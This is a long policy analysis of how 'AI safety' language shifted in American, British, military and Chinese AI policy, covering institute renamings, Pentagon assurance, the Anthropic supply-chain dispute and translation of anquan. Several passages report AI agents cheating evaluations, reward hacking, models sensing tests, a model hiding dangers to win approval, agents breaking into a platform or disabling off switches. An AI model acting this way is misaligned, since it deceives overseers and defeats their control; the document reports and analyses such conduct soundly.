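The American institute's priorities changed before its name did. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent new instructions in March 2025 to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It also dropped the development of tools for labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin. Instead, it asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and asked one working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

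Smith (2025) notes that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in a model's answers. The word "bias" therefore stayed in the instructions, but its meaning changed from unfair treatment of groups of people to political slant. The new phrase came from Trump's January order and does not concern China, although the line about America's global position does.

### The Commerce Department's statement

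On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" appears in the Commerce Department's statement only as part of the institute's old name.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he said AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. It makes more sense if the first "standards" were about bias and misinformation and the second about weapons and hacking. Kraus explains that some Republicans took "AI safety" to be a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and Ted Cruz had accused an AI policy group that April of promoting "so-called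 'safety' standards" that served censorship. Lutnick gave no example of a regulation, and the institute was an odd target, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to its tests. In terms of securitization theory, he accused his predecessors of inventing a threat to justify their rules, then used national security to justify CAISI's work.

The main testing duty was to evaluate capabilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had asked for similar tests in a 2024 memorandum, so the new element is the word "demonstrable". Testers can show that a model finds software flaws by having it find one. They can't show in advance that a model will escape human control, only that it has abilities or habits, such as deceiving its operators, that would help it do so. Officials could therefore read "demonstrable"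 as excluding loss of control, although they could also rely on "such as" to include it.

Two more of CAISI's duties concerned foreign AI. The first was to assess "the adoption of foreign AI systems, and the state of international AI competition". The more people use a Chinese model, the more would suffer from its flaws, but adoption is also a measure of market share, which was how David Sacks defined victory. The second was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and CAISI tested DeepSeek for both that September. The statement also mentions vulnerabilities in American systems, but it mentions political influence only in adversaries' systems.

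CAISI's last duty, the one least related to testing, was to represent American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to ensure "US dominance" of international standards. The old institute had also worked abroad on behalf of business. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, it had talked with allies about a level playing field for companies. But the new duty gives CAISI a conflict of interest, because a report that an American model is dangerous would give foreign governments an argument for regulating it.

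Lutnick also expected CAISI to work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, so staff who had joined an institute for AI safety would now help the officials who restrict China's access to AI.

### The G7, the network and the consortium

Two weeks later, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" (G7, 2025). A year earlier, G7 ministers had used Biden's phrase, "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the 2025 statement, in which the leaders' main concerns are strain on power grids and exclusion from the benefits of AI.

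He attributes the change to Trump's influence and rivalry with China, but also to lobbying and the commercial success of AI. France is his best evidence that the first two causes don't fully explain it. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules on general-purpose models. The French start-up Mistral stood to lose from those rules.

The institutes' international network changed its name that December. Nine countries and the European Union had launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to study the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". Its members also promised "technical alignment on AI safety research", meaning that the institutes would agree on methods. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International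 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same members and Britain as coordinator. The UK government attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members probably found a name about measurement easy to accept because it didn't make them choose between Britain's "security" and America's "innovation". It also commits them to less, since measuring a danger is only the first step towards reducing it. The members kept working together, and later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

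In the United States, NIST had also assembled more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations in an AI Safety Institute Consortium. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and focused it on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI. One of its six working groups, on chemical and biological security, was restarted after work on this favoured subject had lapsed for a time.

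Another group, whose title begins with "Bias Effects", brought back some of the subjects that NIST had cut in March 2025. It would work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive data. But its purpose was to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so the concern was that a false answer might mislead an analyst, whereas earlier it had been with the public. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had published almost nothing about the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to say how much else changed.

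### A second American renaming

That autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because he thought the older term undersold the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeat those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI".

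This renaming didn't change the institute's tasks, but it may cause more confusion than the first. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that nobody has built and that many of them fear. In CAISSI's list of duties, however, "commercial SI systems" are the chatbots and agents that companies already sell. An official who promises to secure super intelligence may therefore only mean testing the next chatbot for hacking skills. By October 2026, NIST was asking new consortium members for expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance" and in security vulnerabilities, but not in safety.

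### What stopped and what continued

The table compares the tasks that the two governments announced before and after the renamings of 2025. What the staff did may differ.

| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Stopped; other programmes in the department took it on | Stopped; "ideological bias" replaced it |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | In the 2023 pledge, but not among the 2025 tasks | Watermarks and labels disappeared from the tasks |
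| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Continued | Continued |
| Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse images | Grew, with a new team | Not among the 2025 tasks |
| Loss of control | Continued, with grants and tests of autonomy | Not named in the 2025 tasks |
| Foreign models | Same tests whatever the origin | Extra tests of adversaries' models for covert behaviour and political influence |
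| Foreign regulation | No task | New task of resisting it |

The entry on loss of control does not prove that American staff ignored the subject. CAISI's page features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is behavior their testers did not intend. But none of CAISI's announced duties required this work, so a new director could end it without changing the mission.

### Continuity or a harmful narrowing

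Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed Lutnick's announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, on "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also called the primary role "more or less the same". The group lobbies the administration, so it has reason to praise what it hopes to preserve, but the table largely supports Carson's reading on weapons and hacking. In May 2026, after Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws, the government announced that CAISI would evaluate new models before release, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). This also fits Carson's reading, since Biden had asked the same institute for such tests in 2024.

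Continuity in the institutes' work doesn't explain why a testing body would resist foreign regulation or stop working on labels for AI-made content. Critics who saw a harmful narrowing can explain why the labelling work stopped, and their warning about malfunction fits the American institute's list of duties better than the British institute's record. The problems may not divide cleanly anyway. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that one can't simply file one problem under bias and another under content.

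Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear models for military use before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025). Her criticism applies even if an institute keeps all its tasks. She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence. Kyle had announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic on the day he renamed the institute.

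Money also matters more than either reading suggests. Carson also said that Congress must give CAISI enough resources and authority. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that by November 2026 CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research.

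Treating the tests as a national security matter also affects who may run them and who sees the results. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISSI's senior officials. Some people told the Associated Press that this might bring the centre more influence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, saw it as an attempt to make model safety a matter of executive discretion and secrecy.

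Reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed the models. If the reports were right, an American effort to restrict access to the models had kept an ally from testing whether people could control them. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, never confirmed a general loss of access, but in October he announced that the British institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

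## Safety as dependable performance in the US military

Heidy Khlaaf warned that superficial tests might clear AI models for military use before they were ready. She meant safety in the engineering sense, in which a system does its job dependably and causes no more harm than people have agreed to accept. The US military wrote this idea into its rules for AI, and in 2026 it had a dispute with one of its suppliers over what counts as dependable.

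### The autonomy directive

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator, including those that a person supervises and can override. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, summarises the reviews that such a weapon must pass. Before formal development begins, a panel has to verify that:

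- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
- the weapon finishes an attack in the time the commander intended, or else gets new orders or stops
- the design and the plan for using it account for the risk to anyone or anything that is not a target
- testers plan to try it under realistic conditions, including interference by an enemy

Before the weapon goes into service, another review checks that the testing was adequate and complete. The purpose is to avoid "loss of effective control" and "unintended engagements", meaning attacks the commander did not want.

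This last phrase overlaps with what AI researchers call loss of control, but the guidebook's table of certification issues attributes the military kind to poor teamwork between people and machines, weak worst-case performance, and enemy tampering. The table does not mention a system with its own goals. The department also wants control in the technical sense. Its AI should be "governable", so that commanders can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

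### How assurance works

Aircraft testers can measure an aircraft's behaviour at a few points and estimate the rest, because they know from physics that it changes smoothly except in certain places, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns its testers that in most cases no theory predicts where a machine-learning model's behaviour will change suddenly. Some models are brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different answer. Standard statistical test plans therefore tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. The department wants testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, partly by searching for failures and using the result of each test to choose the next.

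A list of passed tests is not enough for such a system. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed a procedure for what engineers call assurance. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. They define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, without introducing unacceptable risks. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

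1. Developers describe the system's scope, which includes its mission, its operating environment, its expected use and foreseeable misuse.
2. They state what must be true of the system, starting with the general claim above and dividing it into narrower ones, such as how rarely it will misidentify a target.
3. They decide what evidence would support each claim and who will judge it.
4. They gather the evidence through tests, simulations, audits and inspections, fix what fails, and test again.
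5. The people responsible accept or reject the resulting argument, which is called an assurance case.
6. Once the system is in use, its operators watch for changes in its performance or surroundings. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when unexpected risks appear.

The guidebook's glossary has no entry for "safety", but it defines related terms. A hazard is "a real or potential condition that can lead to a harm", and risk combines the severity and likelihood of a harmful event. A harm is an "undesirable impact to individuals, property, environment, society, or mission outcomes". Including the mission makes sense for a weapon, because soldiers may die if it doesn't fire. But this means that missing a target and killing a bystander both count as harms, and Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme to decide how much of either is acceptable.

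They also wanted to combine checks that separate offices now run. A safety board may find a robot's mechanics reliable, and security testers may find none of the usual software flaws. Yet anyone involved may still not have checked whether a patterned sticker could fool the robot's vision and make it swerve.

### A model that passes its tests and fails in new terrain

Suppose a drone carries a model that is meant to distinguish missile launchers from other vehicles. Its developers train and test it on images of a desert, where it finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. The army then sends the drone to a wooded farming valley, where branches hide the launchers and some farm machinery resembles them. There the model finds only 70% of launchers and wrongly flags 10% of other vehicles. Launchers are also much rarer in the valley than in the test images and make up only one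 in 50 vehicles.

| | Test images | Desert in wartime | Valley in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Launchers found | 475 | 19 | 14 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 10 | about 20 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 98% | 49% | 12.5% |

Nearly every alarm was right in the test, but seven out of eight are wrong in the valley, and each false alarm could lead to an unintended engagement. Even in the desert, where the model works exactly as well as it did in the test, about half the alarms are wrong because there are so few launchers to find. The test images differed from the battlefield in both terrain and mix of vehicles.

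A careful assurance case would have limited the claim to open desert and a stated mix of vehicles. The approval would then no longer apply if a commander sent the drone to the valley. If the developers had described those limits too vaguely, operators who recorded false alarms could still catch the problem soon after the move.

That depends on how far the operators trust the model. A crew that knows only the test results may approve the model's alarms without checking them carefully. A crew that has seen dozens of false alarms may start to ignore the model and miss the 14 real launchers it found. The Department of Defense wants testers to study operators' trust too, and to aim for "calibrated trust", in which people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies.

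### What good test results can't show

Testers need a great many trials to rule out rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that n trials reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. For less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000.

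The formula assumes that the system behaves in the field as it does in tests. A model that plans supply convoys, for example, might learn in training to produce whatever plans officers approve. Its plans would look good in every exercise, but some would look good because they left out a danger that an officer would have objected to, and nobody would find out until a convoy ran into it. More trials of the same kind would improve the model's record without exposing the problem. The assumption can also fail when a model can tell that people are testing it, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to.

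The guidebook addresses part of this problem by telling testers to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score it, as the boat-racing agent did. It also tells evaluators to check the "alignment of the training reward function with mission priorities". This use of "alignment" is close to the technical sense, but it applies to the scoring rule rather than to what the model learned. The requirement for an off switch also helps, but operators will use it only after they notice something wrong. The Action Plan's research on interpretability and control might eventually give testers better evidence about a model's goals.

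### Whether a race lowers the standard

Assurance also depends on someone deciding how much risk to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over that decision and used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of technological risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, and a far lower target for designers. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race doesn't by itself force a country to lower its standards.

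Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" in the traditional sense of preventing undesirable or hazardous effects on a system's surroundings, and argue that AI companies have stripped related terms of their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have used the term for claims such as a model not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a setting or a number. The strictest of the four standard levels for safety equipment allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed. By the formula above, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system meets even this limit.

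They also reject alignment as a measure of safety, because it concerns a system's goals, while engineers ask what harm the system causes, even when it works as intended. They are right that a perfectly obedient targeting system can still kill civilians. But by their own definition, a system that pursues a goal its operators didn't choose is also a hazard, since it can damage its surroundings. Alignment is hard to measure, but that is a poor reason to exclude it from safety.

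"Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security" argues that a country may weaken itself by rushing unreliable AI into its armed forces for fear of falling behind, which the paper's subtitle calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with their training data. As evidence that standards have slipped, the paper cites a Pentagon task force on testing foundation models, which ended in 2024 with the creation of a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation" whose testing methods remained unclear. The change fits the paper's argument, but it doesn't prove that anyone approved a system the older standards would have rejected.

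Testing can also be slow for reasons unrelated to caution. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes several ways to make it both faster and more rigorous. Operators should work with developers early, when mistakes are easy to fix, and contracts should require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Programmes should share simulation tools instead of each building its own, and officials should turn principles such as "equitability" into something testers can measure. CNAS also wants safety rules for tests to reflect that uncrewed aircraft put no pilot at risk. Kapusta and colleagues likewise expected clear requirements to save time.

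These proposals would reduce the conflict between speed and rigour but not remove it, because a commander may still want a system before testers have finished looking for its worst failures.

### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, by then titled Secretary of War, told the armed forces that "speed wins". His strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) also called for "Military AI Dominance", quoting Trump's executive order of a year before. It mentioned adversaries but did not name China. The word "safety" does not appear in the unclassified text, but the memorandum also has a classified annex.

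Hegseth wanted the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. If he meant the technical sense, he was telling the armed forces to use systems that may not do what their operators intend, and he set no limit on how imperfect the alignment could be. He may instead have meant agreement among offices, so that projects needn't wait for everyone's approval. Elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement with policy, which favours the second reading. But many of the people carrying out the strategy worked with AI and could easily read the word in its technical sense.

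His sentence about testing is also unclear. He wanted to eliminate "blockers to" several things, including data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Literally, this means he wanted to remove obstacles to testing, as CNAS does. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he probably counted testing among the obstacles.

The practical instructions are plainer:

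- A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office would measure how fast projects put AI into use.
- Suppliers would have to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers would treat this as a "primary procurement criterion".
- Decisions about funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how much it helped the mission.

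Directive 3000.09 is a departmental rule, not a statute, so the board's authority may extend to the directive's reviews, although Hegseth didn't mention it. The 30-day target also leaves little time for assurance. Clark estimates that a search for hidden behaviour alone would take up all of that time, and Kapusta and colleagues want a new assessment after every major change.

Hegseth expected the military to find problems while using AI systems, through constant experiments and feedback from operators "within days not years". That is a sensible way to improve a chatbot that summarises documents, and one of his seven leading projects would give such models to three million staff. Another would develop AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The first sign of a fault in these agents may be a death,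 but he set the same expectations of speed for both projects.

Hegseth's memorandum also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI" from protection against systems that fail to protection against developers who restrict what their systems may do. Eleven months earlier, the department's guidebook had used the phrase for systems that are safe, secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth instead asked for models without ideological "tuning" and without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 90 days to develop benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. He didn't withdraw the older list, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

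### The dispute with Anthropic

One of those developers, Anthropic, already had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first company to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

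Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he gave a different kind of reason for each exception. He called mass surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", even where the law had not caught up with it. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to American defence, but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets alone, and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said the department had not accepted his offer to help make these systems more reliable.

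Amodei also said the department had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

The department saw the matter as a question of who commands. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the argument more carefully that August. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,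 but thought that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is also an argument about dependability. An officer who relies on Claude needs to know that it won't refuse an order halfway through an operation, since a refusal could harm what Kapusta and colleagues call mission outcomes. Amodei was worried about the harm to people if the model attacked the wrong target. Kapusta and colleagues include both harms in their definition but don't rank them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to the best of its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected "a single government mission". If so, the department was worried about future operations, much as Amodei was worried about future weapons.

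Starr's principle that engineers should measure risks and let society decide whether to accept them gives the department some support, because Amodei is not an elected official. But society can only decide well if someone has measured the risks. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate for Claude in weapons, and Hegseth's memorandum sets no maximum failure rate for weapons.

### Two courts, two laws

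Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's suppliers, and Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. The department then gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the country was in the middle of major combat operations and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the change. The long removal period is hard to reconcile with the department's claim of an urgent danger, though replacing software in wartime takes time whatever the reason.

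Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a company enforcing its contract in good faith does not fit that definition. The opening lines of its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe the government's evidence as "slim".

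The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with military purchases "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as finding that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions".

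By that reasoning, a model can be a supply chain risk because its training worked. Alignment in Christiano's sense depends on who the operator is, and here the developer and the customer wanted different things. The more reliably Claude followed Anthropic's restrictions, the less the department could count on it for the tasks those restrictions prohibited.

Two of the judges had also worried that the training might not work. At the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges used this to justify the government's distrust of the supplier, whereas Amodei had used much the same observation to argue that people should not let such models choose targets by themselves. Yet all large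 models are unpredictable, so this gives the department no reason to prefer another company's model unless that company imposes fewer restrictions.

In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They included Jake Sullivan, who had presented Biden's AI memorandum in 2024. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons later. They also warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Such an incentive to drop safeguards is plausible, but a developer that can do without military business can keep them, because the ruling covers only the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it.

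The officials also cited the rivalry with China, arguing that the government could lose access to advanced AI because of the ruling. They noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity capabilities. Hegseth had cited the same rivalry to justify his demand for models without restrictions.

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would settle what "manipulate" means in a procurement law, but the reviewers and testers who apply Directive 3000.09 would still decide whether a model is dependable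 enough to choose its own targets.

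## The same words in Chinese policy

American and British officials could drop "safety" and keep "security" because English has a word for each. Chinese has only *anquan* (安全) for both, so Britain's AI Safety Institute and its AI Security Institute have the same name in a word-for-word translation. Translators usually have to choose between the two ideas when they put Chinese policy into English, even though the officials who wrote it didn't have to.

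### One word for several dangers

Chinese authors use *anquan* for dangers that have little in common. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and wants developers to plan for the worst case and build in redundancy, as a safety engineer would. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, write about political *anquan*. They fear that AI will distance some people from official ideology and weaken the public's attachment to the political system. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor, discusses China's Cybersecurity Law, which has included an article on AI since January 2026. His main example is criminals who copy faces and voices to defraud people.

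Translators sometimes have to render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security" in the same sentence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government-linked research institute, compares AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan*, and finds that the defences for AI are less developed. In English these usually become "AI safety", "network security" and "data security", which sound like different kinds of thing.

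The choice can also change what a political statement seems to be about. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting on AI of the Politburo, a top leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party. In Xinhua's Chinese report, he wanted to 推动我国人工智能朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展. Two translations are possible:

- to promote the healthy and orderly development of China's AI in a beneficial, **safe** and fair direction
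- to promote the healthy and orderly development of China's AI in a beneficial, **secure** and fair direction

The official English version, in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "safe", which will probably make a Western reader think of chatbots that don't harm their users. "Secure" suggests AI that enemies can't attack or turn against the state. "Safe" fits the neighbouring words, "beneficial" and "fair", which describe what AI does for people, but much of the rest of the speech is about mastering advanced chips and relying on China's own technology, which fits "secure" better. Xi may well have meant both, and neither English version conveys that.

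Translators render *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", in different ways. Cowhig (2026) translated an article by China's minister of state security, using "security" in the title but "safe" in a phrase that echoes one of Xi's. When 17 Chinese companies signed an *anquan* pledge in December 2024, the English version called it "AI safety and security". The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, puts development first in its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

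### Two meanings of "controllable"

The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), also has two uses in AI policy. In the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "independent and controllable", it describes technology that no foreigner can cut off. At the April 2025 meeting, Xi called for AI hardware and software of this kind. Yang Jianlei (2026) writes in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript* that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies lead the main software frameworks for building deep-learning models.

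*Zizhu kekong* is the Chinese counterpart of "control" in the American sense of denying China technology. China is trying to stop needing the chips that the Commerce Department tries to keep from it. Self-sufficiency would also defeat David Sacks's plan to gain influence through dependence. These policies don't affect whether people can switch an AI system off.

Xi used *kekong* differently at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, when he said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Elsewhere in the speech he spoke of control in the technical sense, saying that people must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control" (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). A commentary on the website of *Qiushi* (2026), the Party's leading theoretical journal, explained "safe, reliable and controllable" more loosely. The writer asked for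 controllable risks, traceable processes and clear responsibility, and gave biased algorithms and misused data as examples. So even without *zizhu* before it, *kekong* may refer to ordinary risk management rather than control over a machine that resists its operators.

The two kinds of control overlap when an outsider can operate a system remotely, since its owner then has neither independence nor full oversight. They can also conflict. If a Chinese ministry replaced a closed American model with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which resisted hijacking for less time in CAISI's tests, the ministry would become more independent but might lose control of its agents more easily.

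### Whose values a model must follow

China's government has answered Gabriel's question of which values to build into AI in much more detail than Trump did in his order on "woke AI". In 2023, regulators issued interim measures requiring generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China released standards that turned such demands into tests, according to the China Media Project. Developers have to filter their training data, follow set methods for labelling it, and guard against 31 risks. Violations of core socialist values come first and include "undermining national unity and social stability".

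Each developer must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language the service supports, and update it at least once a month. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions. To do well on them, a model has to treat advocating human rights as something that can threaten state power, and democratization in Taiwan as undermining national unity. The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's recommended a few but also promoted official initiatives.

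Developers do this with much the same methods that American companies use to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. In Christiano's terms, the state has made itself one of the principals. The Chinese rules also go further than Trump's order, because a developer must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet the agency's standards before it can lawfully launch the model.

A question bank can test a model's answers but not its goals. Zhong Yan (2026) made this point on *Qiushi*'s website after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong wrote that even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, its behaviour as a whole may not be, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps in a way its designers never imagined. Zhong did not criticise the Chinese standards, but the argument applies to them, because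 an agent could give the approved answer on Taiwan and still disable its own off switch.

Some Chinese work does concern models' goals and dangerous abilities, such as Fangcun's shutdown tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that several Chinese institutes check models both for answers that harm the country's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. It adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The vocabulary can hide the difference between political and technical work. In June 2026 the editors of *Red Flag Manuscript* listed "value misalignment" (价值失准) among AI's risks without saying whose values they meant.

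### How loss of control entered official documents

Chinese scientists worried about the danger before their government did. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to a small group in the late 2010s, and think it became respectable in Beijing partly because prominent Chinese experts attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which included the risk that AI might one day escape human control. The committee gave this risk more attention in a revision the following year. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security", so it is less odd in Chinese than in English for a cybersecurity committee to write a "safety" framework.

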